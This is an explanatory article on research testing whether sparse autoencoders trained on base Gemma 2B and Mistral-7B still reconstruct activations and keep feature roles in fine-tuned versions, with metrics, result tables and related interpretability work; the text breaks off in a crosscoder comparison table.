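# Taras Kutsyk's results on SAE transfer between Gemma base and instruction-tuned models

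## The question and the models tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few simpler pieces. Interpretability researchers train an SAE on one particular model, then study the pieces to work out how the model arrives at its outputs. But developers usually fine-tune a base model, which has learned only to predict general text, by training it further to hold conversations, write code or do mathematics. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024) tested whether an SAE trained on a base model still works on a fine-tuned version of it.

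A base model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) is said to transfer if it keeps its quality when applied, unchanged, to a fine-tuned version of that model. Whether SAEs transferred depended on the model. For first-generation Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, the base SAE failed on a version fine-tuned on Python code, where its reconstructions of the model's internal state were less accurate than a constant guess. For Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, the base SAE mostly transferred to a version fine-tuned on mathematics, with some loss of accuracy.

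The work began as a project for AI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and the course deadline shaped much of it. Kutsyk was a master's student at the University of L'Aquila and a scholar in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. Mencattini was studying for a master's in data science at EPFL in Switzerland. The authors published their results as a blog post and then took a version to a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences, as Mencattini announced in *Sae Transfer Neurips*. The workshop, UniReps' *Unifying Representations in Neural Models* (2024), was held in Vancouver on 14 December and covered when and why different neural models learn the same representations. UniReps also carries the post on its blog, dated 6 February 2025, so some listings date the work a year late.

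### How an SAE works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer of the network reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers generally take the residual stream to preserve information from layer to layer, and that people usually train a separate SAE for each layer. The vector's values at a given layer and token are the model's activations there, and the SAE takes these as input.

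Kutsyk and colleagues compare activations to the memory of a running computer program. Someone reverse-engineering a program from its binary code finds where variables are stored in memory and watches how they change. A language model may also have something like variables, which researchers call features. In the post's examples, one feature might track whether the current line is inside a Python for-loop, and another whether a word rhymes with "sunset".

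The individual numbers in the vector are poor candidates for features because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network holds more features than its vector has entries by giving each feature a direction instead of its own entry. The directions overlap, but this does limited harm as long as few features are present at once. Features for poetry and for code, for example, seldom occur together.

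An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activation vector $x$ and produces one number for each feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})_i$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are numbers that the SAE learned in training, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. So a feature is either off, or active with some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

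$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is the bias, a fixed vector that the decoder always adds. If only features 12 and 700 are active, with strengths 4 and 1.5, the reconstruction is $b + 4d_{12} + 1.5d_{700}$. An analyst who knows what features 12 and 700 stand for can then tell what the model was representing on that token. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) still uses the same decoder, and its encoder differs mainly in subtracting the bias first.

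*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) distinguishes two directions for each SAE feature. The encoder's detection direction determines when the feature activates, and the decoder's representation direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Fine-tuning could cause a feature to activate on the wrong tokens, or to activate on the right tokens but add a vector that no longer matches the model's activations.

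An SAE needs more than accurate reconstruction to be useful. Gemma 2B's residual stream has 2,048 entries and the SAE in the post has 16,384 features, eight per dimension, so there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum of features. For example, suppose the allowed directions in a flat plane are east, north and north-east, each of length one. A point two units east and two units north can be written as 2 of east plus 2 of north, or as 2.83 of north-east alone. Both descriptions are exact, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

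Something else has to choose, and in the standard design it is a penalty on activity. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, charges for the total strength of the active features. The number $\lambda$ sets the price. In the example, the two-feature description costs 4 and the one-feature description costs 2.83, so the single north-east feature wins. Whether the model itself works in terms of north-east is a separate matter. The bet is that the model's real features are sparse, each present on only a small share of inputs, so that a sparse description has a better chance of finding them. Kutsyk and colleagues call this a hope, which seems right.

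Researchers check sparsity with L0, the average number of features active on a token. As a rule of thumb, the post says L0 should usually stay below 1% of the total number of features. The sparsity penalty also leaves some features pointing in directions that no activation takes. These "dead features" never activate, so they add nothing to the penalty. If a dead feature activates in a fine-tuned model, it is a sign that the activations have moved to a region absent from the SAE's training data.

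Even on the model an SAE was trained on, replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) addresses this problem by adapting the language model to the SAE. Because of this loss, a poor score on a fine-tuned model means little without the same SAE's score on the base model, and Kutsyk and colleagues measured both.

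### Why transfer matters

One reason to ask whether base-model SAEs transfer to instruction-tuned models is that training an SAE for every instruction-tuned model is expensive. An instruction-tuned model, or chat model, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and converse. If base SAEs transfer, one good SAE works for a whole family of models. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, gives the same reason for asking about reuse.

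The cost argument is weaker than it looks, though. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) adapted a base SAE for Mistral-7B to the chat model with 5 million activations, and it was competitive with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, 160 times as much data. If adapting an SAE takes so little data, failure to transfer is an inconvenience for anyone who cares about a particular fine-tune, but a bigger problem for anyone who wants to cover all of them, since Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had by then reached a million models.

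Kutsyk and colleagues emphasize safety more. Pretraining a strong model takes so much computing power that only a few base models are worth interpreting, and researchers could conceivably interpret each one thoroughly, once. Fine-tuning takes much less, so almost anyone can do it. Earlier studies had shown that a small amount of fine-tuning can erase the safety training that developers put into a model. Kutsyk and colleagues therefore ask, "Is the interpretability of a model as weak as alignment to finetuning?" If it is, a careful safety analysis of a base model would no longer hold once someone had briefly fine-tuned it.

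In the most ambitious version of the idea, researchers would prove a base model safe by tracing which features drive which behaviour, then repeat the analysis on the fine-tuned model with the same SAE. Nobody had such a proof, and the authors concede that "proving safety" is vague. Their experiments test whether the SAE still describes the fine-tuned model at all, which this approach would require.

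A little further training can repair an SAE, but this helps less when its features have already been labelled. The training can shift the SAE's directions, so someone has to check that a feature labelled "deception" in the base model still picks out deception. Skipping the check would be worse, because an SAE that no longer fits the model still produces feature activations. Kutsyk and co-authors expected such an SAE to "hallucinate", listing features with no real connection to the model's activations. An analyst who looked only at the list of features might not notice.

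### The two model pairs

The authors wanted fine-tunes that people might actually use, and base models with a published SAE. They didn't have time to train their own SAEs, so they took two existing SAEs from SAELens, an open-source library.

| | Gemma pair | Mistral pair |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma-2b (first generation) | Mistral-7B v0.1 |
| Base SAE | gemma-2b-res-jb, by Joseph Bloom | mistral-7b-res-wg, by Josh Engels |
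| Place in the model | residual stream, layer 6 | residual stream, layer 8 |
| Number of features | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Fine-tuned model | Gemma-2b-it-finetuned-python-codes, by Dishank Shah | MetaMath-Mistral-7B, by Yu and colleagues |
| Further training | instruction tuning, then Python code | mathematics problems |

Layer numbers start at 0. Gemma 2B has 18 layers and Mistral-7B has 32, so both SAEs are in the first half of their models.

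Both fine-tunes are full ones, in which training could change every layer. People often freeze the early layers to save money, but an SAE attached to those layers would then receive exactly the same activations as before, so its perfect transfer would be worthless as evidence.

The authors used the SAEs unchanged and gave the base model and its fine-tune the same text, drawn from the dataset on which the SAE was originally trained. Any change in the SAE's performance therefore has to come from the model. However, they did not test the Python model on Python tasks or the mathematics model on mathematics problems, which is how people would use them. The results could be better or worse in those settings.

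### What the design leaves out

The two fine-tunes differ in how much training separates them from their base models. Yu and colleagues trained MetaMath directly from base Mistral-7B. Shah trained the Python model from Gemma-2b-it, Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, so two rounds of training separate it from the base model on which Bloom trained the SAE. Kutsyk and colleagues acknowledge this. The SAE's failure on the Python model therefore can't be attributed to the Python training alone.

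Running the base SAE on Gemma-2b-it as well would have shown whether it already failed after instruction tuning or only after the Python training. Kutsyk and his coauthors did not run this test, relying instead on the finding by Kissane and colleagues that base SAEs do not transfer to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B. That finding makes instruction tuning the more likely cause, but it leaves open how much further damage the Python training did, if any.

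The contrast between Gemma and Mistral can't settle what makes an SAE transfer. The pairs differ in model family, size, fine-tuning subject, number of training rounds, and the size and maker of the SAE, and with only one example of each, any of these could explain the gap. As a better experiment, the authors suggest doing the fine-tuning oneself and measuring how the SAE's performance changes as the amount of training grows. They also tested only one layer in each model. Both fine-tunes kept the base model's token vocabulary except for one padding token, so a fine-tune that adds a new language, with new tokens, might behave quite differently.

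Nobody trained an SAE on either fine-tuned model, which limits what the post can show about individual features. Every measurement of a fine-tuned model relies on features learned from its base model. When a reader suggested using the results to find features that fine-tuning had destroyed, Kutsyk replied that the setup could not show this. A base feature that stops responding may be gone, or the fine-tuned model may still represent it in a different direction, and a single SAE can't distinguish the two cases. Kutsyk proposed training one SAE on each model and matching their features by the tokens that activate them. Even then, a feature with no match would count as new only if the base SAE had found every feature in the base model, which Kutsyk called "a pretty strong assumption to make".

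## How well the base SAE reconstructs fine-tuned activations

Kutsyk and colleagues ran 256,000 tokens of the SAE's training text through each base model and its fine-tune, then measured how well the base SAE reconstructed the activations of each. Before using the SAE, they compared the two models' activations directly, since the SAE should reconstruct a fine-tune's activations better if they differ little from the base model's.

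### How far the activations moved

The main measure was cosine similarity. For activations $x$ and $y$ at the same token in the two models, it is

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The average over all tokens was 0.669 for the Gemma pair and 0.965 for the Mistral pair, which correspond to angles of about 48 and 15 degrees. The values for Gemma also varied widely across tokens, while most of those for Mistral were close to 1.

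Euclidean distance, which depends on length as well as direction, showed a similar pattern. The distances averaged around 120 for Gemma and were mostly small for Mistral, but the two aren't strictly comparable because activation sizes differ between model families. In both pairs, the cosine similarity was close to 1 at the first token of a passage and fell to its usual level within a few tokens.

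### Putting the reconstruction back

Next, Kutsyk and his coauthors passed each activation $x$ through the base SAE to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. They ran the rest of the model on the true activations, then on the reconstructions, and compared the two sets of predictions.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The clean loss is the loss with the true activations, and the loss delta is how much the loss rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace them. A delta of zero would mean that the SAE had kept everything the model needed to predict this text. Subtracting the clean loss matters because both fine-tunes predict general text worse than their base models even without an SAE.

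Variance explained measures the reconstruction itself, without reference to the model's predictions:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over tokens, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The denominator is the squared error from predicting $\bar{x}$ for every token, so an SAE that does no better than this scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Some papers, including *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), report the fraction itself, called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It equals $1 - R^2$, so lower is better.

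The table gives all the results, along with L0 (the average number of active features per token) and the share of dead features.

| | Gemma-2b base | Gemma Python fine-tune | Mistral-7B base | MetaMath-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 53.59 | 84.74 | 83.37 | 90.22 |
| Clean loss | 2.65 | 3.29 | 1.78 | 1.94 |
| Loss with reconstruction | 3.16 | 7.50 | 1.93 | 2.10 |
| Loss delta | 0.51 | 4.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
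| Variance explained | 0.97 | −10.27 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Dead features | 48.1% | 0.1% | 0.76% | 0.64% |

For Mistral, using the SAE's reconstructions increases the loss by almost the same amount in the fine-tuned model as in the base model. The increase of 0.16 in the fine-tuned model means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 1.17 on geometric average, compared with 1.16 in the base model. However, the reconstructions are less accurate in the fine-tuned model, where FVU is 0.42 rather than 0.32, so the error is nearly a third larger relative to the variation in the activations.

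For Gemma, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.7 in the base model and 67 in the Python fine-tune. A loss of 7.5 is far too high for any serious use, though it is still better than the loss of about 12.5 from guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens.

A variance explained of −10.27 corresponds to a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 11.27, so the SAE's squared error is about eleven times that of always guessing the mean. Its root-mean-square error is 3.4 times the root-mean-square distance between an activation and the mean. An SAE can do this badly because it builds each reconstruction by summing directions it learned from the base model. When fine-tuning has shifted the activations, the SAE can add long vectors that point the wrong way, which leaves the reconstruction further from the activation than if it had added nothing.

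The sign of the −10.27 matters more than its exact size, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate influence, and a minority of badly reconstructed tokens could account for much of it. The loss delta is less affected by this problem, and it also indicates that the reconstruction fails.

Variance explained is also a poor guide when comparing one model family with another. On the base models, the Gemma SAE captures 97% of the variance and raises the loss by 0.51, while the Mistral SAE captures only 68% and raises it by 0.15. This is likely because an SAE can score well by capturing a few large variations in the activations while losing smaller ones that later layers use to predict the next token.

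Kutsyk and colleagues' baseline measurements are close to those in Bloom's notes on the Gemma SAE, *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, which report an L0 of 53 and a rise in loss from 2.647 to 3.103. The notes describe the SAE as a "quick and dirty" release that is probably under-trained. Bloom had raised the learning rate tenfold to see whether training would go faster, and believed this had produced many more dead features and probably a worse reconstruction. The mediocre quality of the Gemma SAE is therefore another difference between the two pairs, but it can't explain the collapse, because the same SAE worked tolerably on the base model.

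Measuring only L0 would not have revealed the base SAE's failure to reconstruct Gemma's fine-tuned activations. L0 rose by 58% to 84.74 active features, but that is only 0.5% of the SAE's 16,384 features, within the paper's 1% rule of thumb.

### How often each feature is active

L0 is an average over all features, so it can stay moderate while individual features change a great deal. The authors therefore computed each feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active. A feature active on 256 of the 256,000 tokens has a density of 0.001. Densities range over several powers of ten, so researchers plot a histogram of their base-10 logarithms, where this feature has a value of −3.

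Bloom explains how to read such a plot in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. In a healthy SAE, most features lie between about −5 and −3. Features active on more than 1% of tokens are usually hard to interpret, though a few are harmless, such as one for tokens that begin with a space. Dead features have a density of zero, which has no logarithm, so researchers add a tiny constant, which places them at the far left. Bloom regards this histogram as one of the most important things to get right when training an SAE.

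For Mistral, the histograms before and after fine-tuning were nearly identical, and the log densities had a correlation of 0.94. Of the 65,536 features, about 80 fewer were dead in the fine-tune.

For Gemma the correlation was 0.47. The share of dead features fell from 48.1% in the base model to 0.1% in the fine-tune, and the revived features had widely scattered densities. This fall, which would ordinarily be an improvement, is here a sign that the activations had moved away from the SAE's training data, although the revived features were only weakly active. The log densities of features already in use ranged from −4 to −1 in the base model and from −3 to −1 in the fine-tune, with a sharp peak near −2.5, so the rare features had become more common.

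The 0.47 correlation is a little uncertain. The tiny constant determines where the dead features fall on the logarithmic scale, and because nearly half of the features are dead, a different constant could change the correlation.

Kutsyk and his coauthors also plotted how strongly the features were active, using half as many tokens to save memory. On a logarithmic scale, the nonzero activations formed a single bell-shaped curve for the base Gemma model and both Mistral models. The Python fine-tune had three separate peaks, for which the researchers had no good explanation.

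### The tokens left out

The loss and variance figures in the table exclude tokens whose activations have a length above 290 in Gemma or 200 in Mistral. This removed 0.24% of tokens for Gemma and 0.7% for Mistral. These activations are far longer than the rest, and including them made both measures numerically unstable. This exclusion method comes from Kissane and colleagues, who had the same problem.

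Kissane and colleagues also identified which tokens produce the outlier activations. In both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, every outlier was the start-of-text marker. In Mistral-7B, 63% were that marker, and the rest were newlines and paragraph symbols. An SAE trained on one model reconstructs these activations very badly in the other, even in model pairs where SAEs otherwise transfer well. Every later token can draw on the start-of-text marker through the model's attention layers, so one bad reconstruction there can worsen predictions throughout a passage.

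Leaving these tokens out is reasonable when testing whether an SAE handles ordinary text, but it makes the Mistral result a best case. Every text has a beginning and most have line breaks, so anyone using the base SAE on the fine-tuned model would have to skip those positions or train the SAE further to handle them. The Mistral filter also removed about 0.7% of tokens, while Kissane and colleagues needed to remove only about 0.2%, though they worked at a different layer.

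Kutsyk and colleagues did not apply the outlier filter to L0, the dead features or the density histograms, which may explain some of Gemma's strange results. Kissane and colleagues found that outliers inflate L0 when an SAE runs on the opposite model. If each of the 0.24% of Gemma tokens classed as outliers activated nearly all of the features already in use, no such feature could have a density much below 0.0024, which is −2.6 on the logarithmic scale and close to the observed peak. The outliers would also add about 20 to the average L0, which rose by 31 in total. Kutsyk and colleagues did not test this explanation, but redrawing the histograms without the outliers would settle it. Until then, the loss and variance figures are better evidence that the SAE failed on ordinary tokens.

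### Whether similarity predicts transfer

The SAE transferred only for the model pair with more similar activations. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that activation similarity could therefore serve as a screening test that takes little compute. Someone choosing among thousands of fine-tunes could try the SAE only on those with activations similar to the base model's. In their summary, they describe similarity as "highly correlated" with transfer, but in the body of the post they call the link an unproven heuristic.

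The more cautious wording is right because the two pairs differ in many other ways. Model size or the number of features in the SAE would have "predicted" transfer equally well.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the test to work in one direction. Write $S(x)$ for the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, and let $x'$ be the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token. By the triangle inequality,

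$$\lVert x' - S(x') \rVert \le \lVert x - S(x) \rVert + \lVert x' - x \rVert + \lVert S(x) - S(x') \rVert$$

The first term on the right is the SAE's ordinary error on the base model. If $x'$ is close to $x$, the second term is small, and so is the third unless small changes in the SAE's input greatly change its output. The SAE should therefore transfer well when the activations are close. It can also transfer well when they are far apart, if $x'$ has moved somewhere that the SAE's existing directions still describe well. Galichin and colleagues found that base SAEs for newer models still reconstructed activations on tokens where the two models' activations had clearly diverged.

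Cosine similarity can also make transfer look more promising than it is, because the inequality depends on distance and cosine similarity ignores length. Two vectors of length 300 with a cosine of 0.99 are still 42 units apart. This may explain the opening tokens, where similarity was close to 1 in both pairs but Kissane and colleagues found the worst reconstructions.

A better test could use the same models. Kutsyk and coauthors computed a similarity for every token and could also compute each token's reconstruction error. If the heuristic is sound, tokens with lower similarity should have larger errors within each model pair, and each pair has about 256,000 tokens to check. Finding a threshold that works across models would require applying one SAE to many fine-tunes of the same base.

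The 0.965 for Mistral was measured only on pretraining-style text. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems could considerably change how a model processes equations while barely affecting how it processes news articles.

### What a reconstruction can leave out

A small loss delta does not prove that the SAE's error, $x - \hat{x}$, is unimportant. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a later paper by Kutsyk with Hua, Rigg and Assis, studies such errors in Gemma 2 2B, from the next generation of Gemma. Its SAEs were trained on that model, so the experiment concerns the limits of SAEs in general, not transfer.

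The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". Replacing the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages over all the test sentences, in every layer but the final two, removed any information they carried about the particular sentence. The score dropped to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every component averaged out.

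The authors then kept the errors averaged but restored about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original strengths, and the score recovered to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers seem to contain information that the model uses to build those later features. This information might consist of ordinary features that the SAEs had failed to learn. The authors leaned towards another explanation, that the model builds a feature over several layers and an SAE at any one of those layers doesn't represent the unfinished pieces as features. They could not tell from their experiments which explanation was right.

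A reader suggested that removing the errors may break later layers simply by giving them unfamiliar input. Kutsyk thought this plausible but pointed out that inserting the errors from a sentence with the other verb form pushed the model towards that form. Disruption alone would not be expected to favour a particular answer.

The loss delta averages over all kinds of text, so it can stay low even when a narrow ability gets much worse. In MetaMath, the base SAE leaves 42% of the variance unexplained, ten percentage points more than in base Mistral. Some of the unexplained variance could be mathematical computation that the model hardly uses on general text. Measuring the loss delta on mathematics problems would test this directly.

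## Whether individual features keep their role

An SAE can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations badly while some of its features still track the same things as before. Each reconstruction is a sum over dozens of features, so a few that add long vectors in the wrong direction can make the whole sum inaccurate. Kutsyk and colleagues also point out that researchers who use SAEs to interpret models interpret the features, not the reconstruction. There was no standard way to trace a behaviour through SAE features in both models, so Kutsyk's team used an easier check, which they call a "(very) rough proxy" for a feature having the same role in both models.

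### How the test worked

The method comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE paper from Anthropic that used it to match features across different models. Kutsyk and colleagues had only one SAE for each pair of models, so they compared how each feature responded to the base model's activations with how it responded to the fine-tuned model's.

They sampled up to 1,000 "regular" features, meaning features active on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 tokens. They ran the same text through both models and recorded the feature's strength at each token $t$, written here as $a_t$ in the base model and $a'_t$ in the fine-tune. Activation similarity is the correlation between the two records:

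$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(a'_t - \bar{a}')}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a'_t - \bar{a}')^2}}$$

A feature has a correlation of 1 if its strength in one model is proportional to its strength in the other, even if it is twice as strong in one of them. Most features are off on nearly every token, so the correlation depends almost entirely on the few tokens where the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens in each model, always at the same strength. If 80 of those tokens are the same in both models, the correlation is about 0.8.

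Logit similarity compares a feature's direct effect on the output in the base and instruction-tuned models. A language model multiplies its final residual-stream vector by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction $d_i$ by the same matrix gives how much the feature would raise or lower each token's score if no later layer intervened. Kutsyk and coauthors computed these effects with each model's matrix and correlated the two resulting lists.

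Correlation is undefined for a dead feature, because its strength is zero on every token. An "activation error" replaced correlation for up to 100 features that were dead in only one of the two models. This error is the absolute difference between the two models' log strengths, averaged over all tokens, where log strength is the base-10 logarithm of the strength plus $10^{-10}$.

| | Gemma pair | Mistral pair |
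|---|---|---|
| Mean activation similarity, regular features | 0.39 | 0.958 |
| Mean logit similarity, regular features | 0.952 | 0.9996 |
| Mean activation error, features dead only in the base model | 0.025 | 0.0003 |

### Which features survived

Most of the Mistral features had an activation similarity between 0.9 and 1, so they respond to nearly the same tokens in MetaMath as in the base model. That result comes from layer 8 of 32, and later layers may be less stable. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B further on several tasks and applied an SAE from before that training. After the model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the raw activations in layer 22 of 26 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the similarity of the feature activations had fallen to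 0.557, compared with 0.874 in layer 7. Chopra compared all features at each token instead of one feature across tokens, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.958.

The Gemma scores were low on average but widely spread, and about 10% of the features scored above 0.8. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that if any of these features were interpretable in the base model, they would most likely stay interpretable in the Python fine-tune. However, they had no time to inspect the features by hand, and they warn that the result could be noise.

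Chance is unlikely to explain the high scores, because two unrelated records of 256,000 tokens would almost never have a correlation near 0.8. Extreme tokens are a bigger worry, because correlation gives large values a lot of weight and outliers were not filtered from this test. A feature that is very strong on the start-of-text marker in both models could score highly whatever it does elsewhere. Outliers could also lower the score of a feature that is strong on them only in the fine-tune. Someone could check by recomputing the scores without the outliers and then reading the text that activates the hundred or so surviving features.

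The small activation errors are poor evidence for the authors' conclusion that dead features revive only weakly, and that a little further SAE training would therefore correct them. On the logarithmic scale, inactivity is recorded as −10, a strength of 0.01 as −2 and a strength of 1 as 0, so the error mostly reflects how often a feature is active. Gemma's error of 0.025 corresponds to activity on roughly 0.25% of tokens, or about 640 of the 256,000, and Mistral's 0.0003 to about eight tokens. Better evidence of weakness is that the largest activation among the 100 revived Gemma features was only 1.1.

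That 0.25% is close to the 0.24% of Gemma tokens classed as outliers. The revived features may therefore be responding mainly to outliers, though an average over 100 features isn't enough to confirm this. Only two Gemma features in the sample went from active to dead, with errors of 0.34 and 3.19. By the same arithmetic, the second was active on about 30% of tokens in the base model.

### Why high logit similarity proves little

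Gemma's logit similarity of 0.952 shows that fine-tuning barely changed the unembedding matrix. With only one SAE, the decoder direction $d_i$ is identical in both calculations, so only that matrix can differ. The score would be just as high for a feature that the fine-tuned model now represents in a completely different direction. Kutsyk and his coauthors first took the score as evidence that the surviving features kept their role, but later added a correction.

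As further evidence that the matrix had changed little, the authors report a ratio of 1.117 between the two matrices' Frobenius norms, a measure of overall size. This is weak evidence, since two matrices of the same size can differ in every entry. The direct effect is also a limited measure for a feature in layer 6 of an 18-layer model, because it leaves out any effect the feature has through the later layers.

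Activation similarity is more informative, but it tests only the encoder, not the direction that the decoder adds. Because the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned Gemma's activations so badly, Kutsyk and his coauthors concluded that they could not tell which features had kept their directions.

### Using the Gemma SAEs on images

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Are SAE features from the base model still meaningful to LLaVA?*, looked at what the features respond to. They applied Bloom's SAEs for Gemma 2B to LLaVA-Gemma, a version of the model that accepts images. An image encoder turns each picture into vectors for small patches, and a connector network translates these into a form the language model can process like text tokens. According to *LLaVA-Gemma* (2024), the second stage of training adjusts both the language model and the connector on 665,000 examples. The SAEs were therefore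 running on a fine-tuned Gemma and on image inputs, which were absent from their training.

The images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each class, Chen and colleagues listed the features that appeared in the most images, with automatically generated descriptions of what each feature responds to in text. In layer 0, the top feature for dolphins concerned cooking recipes and server deployment. In layer 10, the top feature concerned underwater animals and marine research, and it appeared for 88 of 100 dolphin pictures. Pictures of skyscrapers activated a layer 10 feature for physical structures, but also one for character names and storytelling. In layer 12, pictures of clouds activated a feature for cloud computing.

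Some of these matches are unlikely to be accidents. However, the researchers had first removed every feature that appeared in more than 1,000 images, partly because those features might have failed to transfer. The lists therefore make the SAE as a whole look better than it is.

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict an image's class from its SAE features. It reached a macro F1 score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro F1 combines the share of images assigned to a class that belong there with the share of the class's images that the classifier finds, then averages the result over the classes. The image encoder alone scored 0.85, and ResNet, a standard image network, scored 0.75. A linear classifier using the model's activations at the end-of-image token scored only 0.48, but it used one token, while the SAE features came from 576 image patches.

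The 0.83 score shows that the features carry information about the image, but not that they keep their meaning. The classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can use any consistent pattern. If the "cooking recipes" feature reliably activated for dolphins, it would help the classifier as much as a real dolphin feature. Comparing the result with a classifier trained on the raw activations of the same 576 patches would show whether the SAE contributes anything.

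The group repeated the experiment with a newer vision-language model, PaliGemma 2, and SAEs for Gemma 2. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the results as promising but preliminary, and say that how well SAE features correspond to concepts people understand is still an open question.

### Telling a lost feature from a moved one

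As Kutsyk told a reader, a single SAE isn't enough to distinguish a lost feature from one that changed direction. The reader had also asked whether an SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model would have features that are dead in the base model. Such features might show how much of instruction tuning consists of learning to recognise new things and how much consists of responding differently to things the model already recognised.

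Kutsyk thought that if the feature activates on the same tokens in the base model, this test shows that the base model has it. If the feature doesn't activate, the test can't show that the base model lacks it, because the base model may have it in another direction.

The reader then suggested training a small single-layer network to predict a feature's activations from another model's residual stream. If it predicted them well, that model would have the feature, whatever its direction. Kutsyk worried that the network would be learning from noise, since the base SAE's output on the fine-tuned model may be meaningless. That objection applies only if the training targets come from the fine-tuned model. The network could instead use the fine-tuned model's residual stream to predict the feature's activations on the base model, where the SAE works. Accurate predictions would show that the fine-tuned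 model still contains the information, but not that it uses it.

Kutsyk proposed matching the features of two separately trained SAEs. A feature's activations over a fixed text don't depend on its direction, so they could still be used to match a feature whose direction had changed. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) uses this approach on small models, treating features as the same if their activations correlate above 80%. It follows a feature for variable assignment from a Python model into versions fine-tuned on the programming language Lua and on children's stories, and then into a model merged from the two. The matches had a mean correlation of 85.1%. Another feature disappeared during fine-tuning.

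A feature may lack a match in the other model's SAE only because of randomness in SAE training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent than a newer type. Anyone comparing a base model with its fine-tune would therefore need a second SAE trained on the base model, to measure how many features go unmatched when the model hasn't changed.

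Features that recur across training runs may be a safer basis for comparison. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that recurring features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature, one that does not recur, matters little on its own.

### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single set of features for two models at once. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard tool for comparing a model with its own fine-tune. At each token, the crosscoder reads both models' activations and gives feature $j$ a single strength $f_j$. It then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate set of directions:

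$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

A feature can therefore have a different direction in each model and still count as one feature. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction, which suggests that it exists only in the chat model.

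In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this inference can fail. They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 features and an average of about 100 active per token. One used an L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. They sorted features into three categories by the relative lengths of their two directions. Some features fall between the categories, so the counts don't add up to the total.

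| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
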